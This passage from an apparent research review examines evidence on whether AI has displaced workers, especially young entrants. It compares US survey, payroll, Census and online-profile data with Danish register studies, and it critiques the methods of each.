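Here U is the starting unemployment rate, f is the average job-finding rate, and α measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. Ahn and Carollo set U to 4 percent and f to 0.3, and estimate that AI widened the spread by 0.8 percentage points after November 2022. The formula then gives 0.14 percentage points of extra unemployment with α at 0.3, their preferred value, and 0.09 points with α at 0.5.

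The two methods agree fairly well, but the second only weakly confirms the first. To measure the spread, Ahn and Carollo predicted each unemployed person's chance of finding work from their AI scores, age, sex, education and a few other characteristics. They estimated the weight of each characteristic from 2023–2026 data and applied those weights to every year since 2012. With fixed weights, the spread can widen only if the characteristics of the unemployed change, and adoption scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025. The method therefore partly builds in a spread that widens as adoption grows.

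The weights may also include differences that predate language models. In the 2023–2026 data, people with high exposure and high adoption were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in a given month than people low on both, after controlling for the other characteristics. The unadjusted gap between the same groups averaged 5.6 points over 2012–2026, because professionals have always taken longer to find a suitable job.

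Ahn and Carollo tried to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work in a supplementary regression, which estimated that telework raised the monthly chance of finding a job by 73 percentage points. That estimate is too large to be a real effect, and it probably arises because only people who have already found a job can report working from home. The control therefore doesn't settle whether remote work explains the slower job finding.

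In the first half of 2026, the last period in the data, job-finding and job-to-job rates recovered somewhat for workers with high exposure and high adoption, and so did market tightness. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. The labor market as a whole was also picking up, and by late September the economist Guy Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence that the recovery had regained momentum after a pause. If hiring of exposed workers keeps recovering along with the rest of the labor market, the trend estimates will probably come down.

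### Where people go when they switch occupation

Ahn and Carollo measured how often people move, but not where they end up. Xi Song, Jennie Brand and two colleagues studied that question in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*. They used the annual question about last year's main job from the 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 surveys. They kept only people who started in occupations where more than half of the tasks are exposed to AI, and classed occupations as growing, stable or declining based on the government's ten-year job forecasts.

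Song and colleagues' main finding is that people who leave a declining occupation are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one, which they call a "mobility trap". The effect looks much milder in the number of people who made each move. The table converts their figures into a transition matrix for people who switched occupations.

| Outlook for the old occupation | Share who switched in a year | Went to a declining occupation | Went to a stable occupation | Went to a growing occupation |
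|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 10.1% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable | 10.1% | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing | 9.5% | 18% | 33% | 50% |

Of every 100 people who switched occupations, 10.1 moved from one declining occupation to another and 7.4 moved from a declining occupation to a growing one. The ratio of the first group to the second is 1.4, not 5.2.

The larger figure comes from a statistical model of how people choose among more than 400 possible destinations. For someone leaving a declining occupation, the modeled odds of entering another occupation instead of a stable one are 2.44 if that occupation is declining and 0.47 if it is growing. The ratio of these odds is 5.2.

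The model adjusts for the size of each destination. Growing occupations hold about twice as many jobs as declining ones, so if both received the same number of arrivals, the declining ones would draw twice as many people per job. This adjustment alone would raise the ratio from 1.4 to about 2.8. The rest of the gap between 1.4 and 5.2 probably arises because the model lets the appeal of each type of destination vary with age, sex, race, education and year, so the 5.2 appears to describe one reference type of worker and not the average person who switches.

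The same calculation for people leaving stable occupations gives about 3.5, so most of the 5.2 is not explained by starting in a declining occupation. After controlling for the other variables in the model, people from declining occupations are about 1.5 times as likely as people from stable ones to move to a declining occupation rather than a growing one. A note to one of the study's charts describes the odds as comparisons with workers from stable occupations, but the underlying coefficients show that the comparison is with moves to stable occupations.

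A factor of 1.5 is still a real disadvantage, and it is visible in the table without any model. People from every kind of occupation also tend to move to others with a similar outlook, presumably because they look for work that resembles what they know. Over the whole sample, 26.7 of every 100 workers who switched occupations left declining ones and 25.3 entered them, so switching was moving workers toward growth, but very slowly.

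Song and colleagues count a switch as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5 percent higher. For a typical middle-aged worker with a high school diploma, they estimate that about 70 percent of moves between declining occupations bring no such gain, compared with about 66 percent of all moves into stable or growing occupations. People who leave declining occupations are the most likely to move up, at 41 percent compared with 31 percent for people leaving growing ones, partly because declining occupations pay less to begin with.

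The study also provides little evidence about language models in particular. Three of its four survey years came before ChatGPT, and it has no comparison group of declining occupations with low exposure. Its declining occupations are those the government forecasts will decline, and these forecasts may reflect offshoring or changing tastes as much as software.

The rate at which people switch occupations gives almost no early warning. It was the same in declining and stable occupations, and half a percentage point lower in growing ones. The destinations differed a great deal, so a monitor could instead track the share of people leaving declining occupations who move to another declining one, which was 38 percent. Each survey year includes about 1,600 people who left a declining occupation, so a rise from 38 to 42 percent would only just stand out from chance.

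### The mix of occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has changed the job market little comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers tracked how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations at greatest risk should have been losing workers.

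They used a dissimilarity index, which compares each occupation's share of all workers at two dates. The standard formula is:

index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share now − share at the start|

If clerks fall from 20 to 18 percent of workers, nurses rise from 10 to 12 percent, and nothing else changes, the absolute changes add up to four percentage points. The index is half of that, or two percentage points, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. Halving the sum avoids counting each job twice, once in the occupation that shrank and once in the one that grew.

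The researchers calculated the same kind of index for earlier technologies and compared how it changed after each one arrived. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports the October 2025 result that the mix of jobs had been changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and had begun before AI was in wide use. The Budget Lab also found no clear relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* also reports no connection between AI use and employment, and says the mix of jobs changed slightly more sharply in the months after AI's launch than after the arrival of computers or the internet.

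This is good evidence against a sudden collapse of white-collar work. It is weaker evidence against gradual displacement, because the comparison periods, when computers and the internet spread, fell during the long decline of routine jobs. An occupational mix that changes at the pace of the 1990s is therefore compatible with considerable displacement.

### How the mix can stay flat while flows change

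The index responds to missing hires if enough hires are missing. In the hypothetical town where employers stopped replacing most departing clerks, clerical jobs fell by 120 out of 3,000, and the index would have risen by four points in a year. Several features of the American data make the response much weaker.

The affected groups are small. Unemployment among the most exposed 4 percent of workers rose by 1.4 percentage points, which removes about 0.06 percent of all jobs and would move the index by about 0.06 points. The decline that the Dallas Fed found among young workers in the most exposed occupations would add about 0.08 points if nothing else changed.

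Departures can also fall along with hiring, which leaves the index unchanged even though outsiders have fewer chances to get in. Ahn and Carollo found something close to this. The two most exposed groups kept nearly the same share of the labor force, while the most exposed group's job-finding rate fell and its members changed employers less often. The shares were stable partly because an unemployed programmer is counted in the programmers' group until taking a different kind of job.

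An index of occupations also can't show changes within an occupation. If a firm replaces two departing junior accountants with one senior accountant, the index shows one fewer accountant but not the loss of two entry-level jobs for young people.

Sampling error also hides small changes. The formula adds up the absolute differences between shares, so errors in individual shares don't cancel out. If the 50,000 employed people in the survey were spread evenly over 500 occupations, comparing two separate months would give an index of five to six points even if the true mix had not changed. With 25 broad groups, chance alone would give about one point. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging many months. Comparing the results with earlier decades also helps, because those figures contain sampling error too. But a true change of 0.06 points would still be far too small to detect.

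The index is therefore a sensible check on claims that AI is transforming the whole labor market, but it is a poor early warning because it measures the accumulated result of worker flows and so changes later than the flows do.

### Disagreement over unemployment

Researchers studying unemployment directly have also drawn conflicting conclusions from the same survey. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that economists at the Economic Innovation Group found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in occupations with higher exposure. The result generally held across exposure measures. Ahn and Carollo, using data to May 2026, found that unemployment had risen most in the most exposed occupations, and they cite work from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis with broadly similar findings.

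Some of the disagreement could come from how researchers group workers by exposure. Suppose someone compared the most exposed fifth of workers with the least exposed fifth. The top fifth would contain all of Ahn and Carollo's top group, where unemployment rose by 1.4 points, and four times as many people from the next group, where it rose by 0.6, for an average rise of about 0.8 points. The bottom fifth would come entirely from the least exposed group, where unemployment rose by 0.4 points without the unscored new entrants and by 0.9 with them. The same data could therefore show unemployment rising more among the most exposed workers or by about the same amount in both groups, depending on whether the researcher counted people looking for their first job as least exposed.

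In a March 2026 study, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory also found only a small, statistically insignificant gap in unemployment between exposed and insulated workers, according to a business guide to the evidence (Digital Applied, 2026). The guide concludes that AI's first real effect has been on entry into work, not on people in mid-career. This matches the fall in job finding that Ahn and Carollo measured, although they also found signs of trouble among experienced workers. Household-survey estimates for young people in exposed occupations rest on very few interviews, so a weak result for that group is not strong evidence either way.

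The survey is particularly poor at tracking graduates. Ahn and Carollo found no noticeable shift toward exposed occupations among new entrants aged 20 to 24 between 2022 and 2025–2026. But more than half of all new entrants have no recorded occupation, so the survey cannot show what work they hoped to do.

When a graduate has no previous occupation on record, researchers can use their field of study instead. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates shifted into lower-paying sectors. The household survey would not count a computer science graduate working in a shop as unemployed or as having left programming.

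## Evidence from payroll and government records

The household survey includes so few young workers that even a large change in their hiring is hard to see. Payroll and tax records cover millions of people and show the month or quarter in which each one joined or left an employer, and some include occupation. In the United States, these records show employers hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, with no matching rise in departures. It is much less clear that the employers using AI are the ones hiring less. Two Danish studies that linked job records to the use of AI at work disagree.

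### Young workers in ADP's records

ADP handles payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's monthly records to track employment by age and occupation. They sorted occupations into fifths by the same GPT-4 exposure scores that Ahn and Carollo used. From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose 6 to 9 percent.

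This comparison could mislead if young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling firms. The November 2025 version therefore compared jobs within the same firm, using a model in which three factors multiply to give the expected number of young workers:

headcount = (firm and month) × (firm and exposure fifth) × (exposure fifth and month)

The firm-and-month factor accounts for anything that changes all of a firm's young employment at once, such as a rise in borrowing costs. The firm-and-fifth factor accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs. The remaining factor shows how employment in exposed jobs changed relative to the least exposed jobs. If a firm starts with 100 young workers in each kind of job and ends with 72 in the most exposed and 90 in the least exposed, the relative decline is 20 percent, because 72 is 80 percent of 90.

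Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16 percent for younger workers and much smaller, statistically insignificant changes for older workers. Their regression estimate was a decline of 15 log points, which is a fall of about 14 percent, from 100 to 86. The 16 percent appears to be the rise needed to get from 86 back to 100.

### What changed in the 2026 revision

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data through June and a new headline figure of 19 percent, which comes from a simpler calculation. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈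 0.81).

The change from 16 to 19 percent is therefore not growth in a single measure. The table converts the estimates to percentage declines.

| Measure for ages 22–25 | 2025 versions | August 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the two most exposed fifths, all firms together | 15% (July 2025 data) | 19% |
| Decline within firms, most exposed fifth | 11% (August), 14% (November) | 7%, or 5% with the August 2025 sample rules |
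| Decline within firms, second most exposed fifth | 10% (August) | 11%, or 12% with the August 2025 sample rules |

The simple shortfall grew, but the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth roughly halved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had added data, improved the match between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores, and filled in missing occupations from each worker's own records where they could (about 30 percent of job titles were missing). Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimate of 5 percent is no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth barely changed and is now the larger of the two, which fits poorly with the idea that more exposure means more displacement.

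The gap between 19 percent and the within-firm estimates suggests that firms employing many exposed young workers grew more slowly overall. High interest rates could cause this, as could AI that lets a firm hire fewer people of every kind. The within-firm comparison removes both effects, so it could correct for other shocks but also understate the effect of AI.

Education also accounts for some of the gap. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and controlling for each occupation's share of college graduates halves this to 9 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range, because AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Relative employment in exposed jobs had also risen about 13 points by mid-2020 in the pandemic boom. It has since fallen about 30, so a return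 to normal can't explain about 17 points of the fall.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Employment of young workers fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of automation use, but it had no clear relationship with the use of Claude as an assistant.

### Fewer hires or more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the decline to hiring. They count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They divide the 12-month total of each by the headcount at the start of the period. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, while a gap opened between the two groups' hiring rates.

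A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. A hiring freeze would therefore hit workers in their early twenties harder in those jobs than in others. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

A headcount of young workers is also a better early signal than a headcount of a whole occupation. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so employers must hire constantly to keep the group the same size. In the earlier example, where 2 percent of workers leave each month, cutting hiring by a quarter shrinks an occupation by about 5 percent in a year. The same cut would shrink the young group by about 10 percent, because workers also age out of it.

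The ADP study measures hires and departures, but not where new hires came from or where leavers went. A young analyst who leaves a bank counts the same whether they join a rival or become unemployed. The results therefore can't fill in a transition matrix.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* uses the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on linked employer and worker records to count hires and separations by age, industry and state. In the fifth of industry-and-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of fewer hires. Yet the hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025 because employment had shrunk, so an official watching only the rate would have thought the problem was over. For example, if a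 group goes from 100 workers and 40 hires a year to 80 workers and 32 hires, its hiring rate is 40 percent both times.

Even the split between hires and departures depends on how they are counted. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares two definitions in the same indicators. The broad one counts every hire, including people who leave within the quarter, while the narrow one counts only hires still employed at the end of the quarter.

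An industry might hire 15 young people in a quarter, lose five of them before it ends, and also lose 12 existing workers. The broad count shows 15 hires and 17 separations, while the narrow count, which leaves out the five short jobs, shows 10 and 12. If employers stop offering the short jobs, hiring falls by a third in the broad count and doesn't change in the narrow one. Employment falls by two with or without those jobs. Meng and Chen found that the shares of the recent decline due to hiring and to separations differed between the two counts.

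They also found that through the end of 2025, employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent relative to young workers elsewhere and to older workers. The same calculation gives similar declines, of 15 to 18 percent, around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs around those recessions, but recently their employment has held up.

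### Who is missing from the payroll data

Compared with the US economy, ADP's sample has a smaller share of shops, restaurants and firms with under ten employees, and a larger share of manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations. The main results cover only full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data throughout, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included part-time workers and firms that entered or left the data.

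The estimated size of the effect depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's records show employment of young workers in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI falling by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey much larger than the CPS, the gap was only 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. The gaps were similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health care and public administration, where the most exposed jobs fell 7 points relative to the least exposed in ADP's records but grew 25 points more in the Census survey. These sectors employ 24 percent of young workers nationally but only 16 percent of those in ADP's sample.

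Young people who once would have joined a consultancy may be taking office jobs in hospitals and schools. Some employers would then have fewer openings, but young workers would not be displaced from the occupation as a whole. Changes to the survey's population weights may also explain part of the discrepancy between the survey and ADP's data. Using raw counts of respondents widens the survey's gap from 2 to 5 points, which is still much smaller than ADP's.

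### Graduates from exposed majors

Payroll records leave out graduates whom no one has hired. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* avoids this problem by starting from people who finished college, whether or not they found work. The 5-point fall it found in initial employment for the most exposed majors therefore takes into account graduates who were not hired.

In *Graduating into Disruption*, Cody Orr, Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren used the American Community Survey to find which occupations recent graduates of each major enter. They averaged those occupations' exposure scores, weighted by the share of graduates in each. If 60 percent of a major's graduates became programmers with a score of 0.8, and 40 percent became teachers with a score of 0.4, the major would score 0.64. The majors' scores reflect jobs that people held before language models spread, so later changes in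 hiring don't affect them.

The outcome data come from Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes, a Census Bureau dataset that links college records to wage records. The researchers set out to measure employment, earnings, time to a first job and the rate of job switching, so the design directly covers the transition from college to work.

A graduate who freelances, moves abroad or starts a master's degree would probably appear in wage records to have no job. If more computer science graduates went on to further study because the job market was poor, part of the 5-point fall would reflect delayed entry into work rather than unemployment. The 13 percent fall in earnings is harder to explain this way, since part of it came from moves into lower-paying sectors. The dataset also leaves out young people without degrees and colleges that don't share their records.

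### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

ADP removes firms' names from the records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't test whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people. Their closest substitute is to compare states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. But states that use a lot of AI also tend to have large technology sectors, which may explain some of the difference.

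Danish researchers can make the comparison at individual workplaces. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2023 and again in late 2024, with about 25,000 complete responses each time. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to a monthly register of the earnings, hours and occupation for every job in the country. The researchers then compared AI adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation, before and after November 2022.

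Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who didn't, by about 9 percent where employers encouraged their use and 4 percent elsewhere, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After allowing for that, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent.

They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. As in the United States, young people's employment fell in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, but it fell no more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They calculate that chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs.

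Hires and departures didn't change noticeably at these workplaces either, but that result is less precise. The researchers could rule out only effects above 0.5 percent of employment a month, which would add up to 6 percent over a year. They also ruled out changes in total hours above 2 percent, which is stronger evidence against large job losses.

Occupational switching was the only transition that changed. By December 2024, chatbot users' hours in their latest occupation had risen more than non-users' hours had, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched occupations also grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped users move into better jobs, or people who had just changed occupation may have found chatbots useful.

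This comparison includes only people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it misses anyone who had already left those occupations, such as a journalist who took a job in a shop. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such cases by following everyone who had worked at the same workplaces before ChatGPT. Those whose employers later encouraged chatbot use did not work fewer hours or leave their occupations more often.

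### Danish firms that adopted AI early

In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, linked the same job register to an official survey in which about 4,000 firms reported whether they used AI. They compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Over two years, employment at the adopters fell about 8 percent below its earlier trend, while average hourly pay did not change. The shortfall was concentrated among workers under 30 and came from reduced hiring, not more separations.

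Employment can fall below trend while still growing, and it grew at both groups of firms. A firm that had been growing by 6 percent a year and then grew by 2 percent a year would be about 7 percent below trend after two years, but larger than before. Employment growth slowed in much the same way at Dutch firms that bought automation.

The size of the shortfall depends on whether the old growth rate would have continued. Bonin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each firm's employment before 2023, a period that includes the post-pandemic hiring boom. If adopters had over-hired in the boom, some of the slowdown would have happened without AI. Subtracting each firm's trend also makes the years before 2023 look flat almost automatically, so their flatness is weak evidence that the comparison is fair. When the researchers weighted the other firms to resemble the adopters more closely, the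 shortfall grew to about 14 percent.

### Why the results differ

The American and Danish studies agree that young people have lost ground in at least some exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so the gap they measure includes everything that has happened to exposed jobs since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that have adopted AI with others employing people in the same occupations, so their comparison leaves out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates or an effect of AI itself.

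If every law firm stopped taking trainees because it expected software to do their work, hiring at firms that had already bought the software would look no different from hiring at the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such a freeze would bias their estimates toward zero. They argue that other spillovers are probably small, because adopters should affect their competitors only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes. That argument is weaker for a translation agency that uses no AI but loses clients who now use chatbots, since its clients are not its competitors.

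It is harder to explain why the Danish studies disagree. One likely reason is that they define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, but 41 percent of workers whose employers took no initiative had still used a chatbot at work. They therefore compared more AI use with less, which would shrink any measured effect. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that reported using any kind of AI with firms that never did. Early adopters may also be unusual firms that would have slowed down anyway. Differences in how the studies handle trends are a less convincing explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on hours or employment even when they allowed adopters to have a different trend.

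The central bank study found no clear divergence in outcomes for young Danes as a whole. Bonin and colleagues suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough for workers to move to other firms through ordinary job turnover. If so, officials watching national employment or unemployment would not see the slowdown at firms that adopted AI.

### How soon a government could have the figures

The table shows what each set of records measures and how old the data were when researchers published them.

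| Records | What they measure | Latest data and delay | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll | Headcounts, hires and departures by occupation and age | June 2026, published six weeks later | Most very small firms, many public employers |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Headcounts, hires and departures by industry and age | End of 2025, released in the third quarter of 2026 | Occupation, the self-employed |
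| Linked graduate records | Entry to work, earnings and job switching | Probably more than a year after graduation | People without degrees, some colleges |
| Danish register and worker survey | Hours, hires, departures and occupational switches | December 2024, published 15 months later | Everyone outside 11 occupations |
| Danish register and firm survey | Headcounts, hires and departures | 2025, presented in June 2026 | Firms with fewer than ten employees |

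ADP's payroll records are available soonest, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now publishes trends from them. The records themselves remain private, so a government would need ADP's agreement to check the results or break them down differently.

Denmark's delay comes mostly from the surveys and the research, since the job register is monthly and the authorities update it continuously. Danish officials could track hiring of young people in exposed occupations without waiting for either study, but they would still have to wait for the next survey to learn whether the employers hiring fewer young people use AI.

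## Evidence from online career profiles and job advertisements

ADP's payroll records can show a young analyst leaving a bank, but not where the analyst went. Online career profiles often show the next job, because people list their employers and job titles with dates. Several companies copy public profiles from LinkedIn and similar sites and sell data on the moves between jobs. Others collect job advertisements, which show what employers are looking for before anyone starts work. Both sources are more detailed than official statistics and can be faster. But they depend on what people choose to post and on software that private companies keep revising, and the evidence from them conflicts on some of the main questions about AI.

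### From profiles to counts of moves

The data company Revelio Labs publishes monthly US employment statistics that draw on about 104 million profiles, or roughly 65 percent of the workforce. Its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes the main steps in producing them.

1. Software deletes fake accounts, using clues such as digits in a name or too few connections for a senior job. It then merges duplicate profiles of the same person.
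2. It matches different names for the same employer, such as "BofA" and "Bank of America".
3. It assigns each job to an occupation. A language model converts the job title, description, skills and career history into a list of numbers, and does the same for each official occupation. The job gets the occupation with the most similar numbers.
4. Another model estimates the moves that people have made but not yet posted.
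5. Weights correct for differences in who keeps a profile. If only a quarter of the nurses in Vermont have one, each of them counts as four nurses.

The company counts a move from one employer to another as a departure from the first and a hire at the second. Because a profile lists both jobs, researchers can also use it to fill in a transition matrix.

Job advertisements can't show transitions because they aren't linked to individual workers. Lightcast, a large supplier of this data, gathers advertisements from company websites, job boards and sites that collect listings from elsewhere, according to *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. If employers respond to AI by not opening new positions, the number of advertisements should fall before employment does.

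### Sources of error

White-collar workers, city dwellers and employees of large firms are the most likely to have an online career profile. Weighting can give nurses the right share of the total, but it assumes that nurses without a profile change jobs as often as nurses with one. People who have a profile may well be more interested in changing jobs.

The profiles also include too few office and administrative workers, many of whom are highly exposed to AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared the unweighted mix of occupations in Revelio's profiles with official figures and found a correlation of only about 0.4. The correlation stayed about the same from 2021 to early 2025, so the profiles are better evidence of changes over time than of levels.

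Profiles also can't distinguish unemployment from other breaks between jobs. A six-month gap could be a job search, parental leave or a course, so profiles can't provide a proper job-finding rate or show how many people have left the labor force.

People often update their profiles late, especially after a layoff. A clerk who loses a job in March but leaves it on the profile until September appears to be employed all summer. Revelio's model uses past delays to estimate these unreported departures. If AI made job searches longer, people might take longer to update their profiles than they did in the past, and the model would undercount departures when accurate counts were most needed. Hosseini and Lichtinger dealt with the delay by downloading the profiles again in April 2026, more than a year after their study period ended, which made the data more complete but no longer timely.

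Assigning occupations with software can create false occupational switches. In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study of LinkedIn profiles, the software put 73.7 percent of test records into the right one of 13 occupational groups. If its errors on two jobs were independent, about 45 percent of people who changed employers but stayed in the same group would appear to have switched occupations. The true share is probably lower, because similar descriptions tend to produce the same mistake twice. Revelio reports its statistics only for broad occupational groups, partly to limit this problem.

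Some advertisements are not for real vacancies. The closest evidence on how common these are is Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), which matches advertisements to hires at the same company, in the same state, role and level of seniority, over six months. Employers now post more than five advertisements for each hire, according to Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's founder. The ratio has been rising for six years. Repeated advertisements, failed searches and hires of people without online profiles also raise the ratio, so it doesn't measure fake vacancies directly. But it shows that advertisements can be a poor guide to hiring. For example, if the ratio rises from four to five while the number of advertisements stays the same, hiring has fallen by a fifth.

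### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger used Revelio's data to study whether firms that adopt generative AI employ fewer junior workers. Their sample covers 281,111 American firms, with profiles from 2015 to March 2025 and 199 million job advertisements from September 2021 onward. They defined an adopter as a firm that had advertised at least one job integrating generative AI into the firm's own work. They searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to discard those that mentioned AI only in passing. This left 10,433 adopters, about 4 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the jobs.

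Hosseini and Lichtinger counted the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels as junior. Software assigns these levels from each person's job, work history and age. They then compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms. The table gives the results of three versions of the comparison.

| Comparison | Estimated decline in junior employment |
|---|---|
| Adopters with other firms, from the start of 2023 | 9% after six quarters |
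| Juniors with seniors at the same firm, adopters with other firms | 9% after six quarters |
| Before and after each firm's first AI advertisement | 8% after eight quarters |

The first two versions treat a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised an AI job in 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month advertised their first AI job, so roughly 5 percent of the eventual adopters had advertised one by the end of 2022. Yet junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected to automate junior work and decided that hiring less was cheaper than laying people off later, but they can't test this with their data.

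Adopters, over half of which are in information or professional services, may instead have been correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger controlled for trends in each industry and found no earlier surge in adopters' junior employment relative to other firms. They also found that adopters had not cut more jobs than other firms after unexpected interest-rate increases between 2015 and 2021, though rates rose much faster in 2022 and 2023.

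The third version is the most convincing, because it measures time from each firm's first AI advertisement. Junior employment showed no unusual change in the two years before that advertisement and began to fall about two quarters after it. A firm might still have planned the AI project and the cut in junior hiring together, for instance as part of a cost-saving program, so the comparison doesn't prove that the software replaced anyone.

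The decline came from slower hiring. Each quarter after 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors than other firms did, relative to earlier trends, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 percent because they divide it by the average of five junior hires per quarter across all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 15 juniors per quarter on average, so the drop is closer to 25 percent of their usual hiring. The net loss of 2.9 juniors per quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters. That is roughly 8 percent of the 225 or so juniors at a typical adopter, which is consistent with the main estimate.

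At firms that adopted AI, employment in the junior jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed junior jobs between late 2022 and early 2025. Among senior jobs, the most exposed kept gaining employment relative to the least exposed. In a sample of advertisements from 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can do disappeared faster from adopters' junior advertisements than from those of other firms, though the difference is only borderline significant.

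### Conflicting results on exposed jobs

Revelio Labs uses the same definition of adoption in its tracker but reaches a different conclusion about junior jobs. In the July 2026 edition, adopters' total headcount had grown 27 percent more than other firms' since October 2022, with senior headcount growing 31 percent more and junior headcount 6 percent more. The tracker covers a later period and a changing set of firms, and adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. In both studies, senior headcount grew relative to junior headcount at adopters, so that result is more reliable than any estimate of whether adopters cut junior jobs.

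The tracker also shows that employment in the most exposed occupations has grown about 4 percent less than in the least exposed ones since ChatGPT's release, with a larger gap among young workers. Job advertisements for exposed occupations fell much further, mainly for junior positions.

Economists at the New York Fed, writing in Liberty Street Economics, examined Lightcast's job advertisements and found little sign of a distinct effect of AI. They measured each occupation's exposure by how much people use Anthropic's AI for its tasks, giving extra weight to uses that automate the work. Advertisements for exposed occupations were already falling relative to others before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel. If the economists are right about the timing, some of the decline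 that Revelio measures from October 2022 continues an earlier trend.

The Dallas Fed used millions of Texas job advertisements and found that after ChatGPT's release, openings fell in occupations whose tasks AI can automate. The decline came from existing firms posting fewer advertisements and shifting them away from exposed occupations, not from firms closing. The disagreement with the New York Fed could reflect differences between Texas and the country, or between the two measures of exposure. Whether a government got a warning from job advertisements could therefore depend on whose analysis it used.

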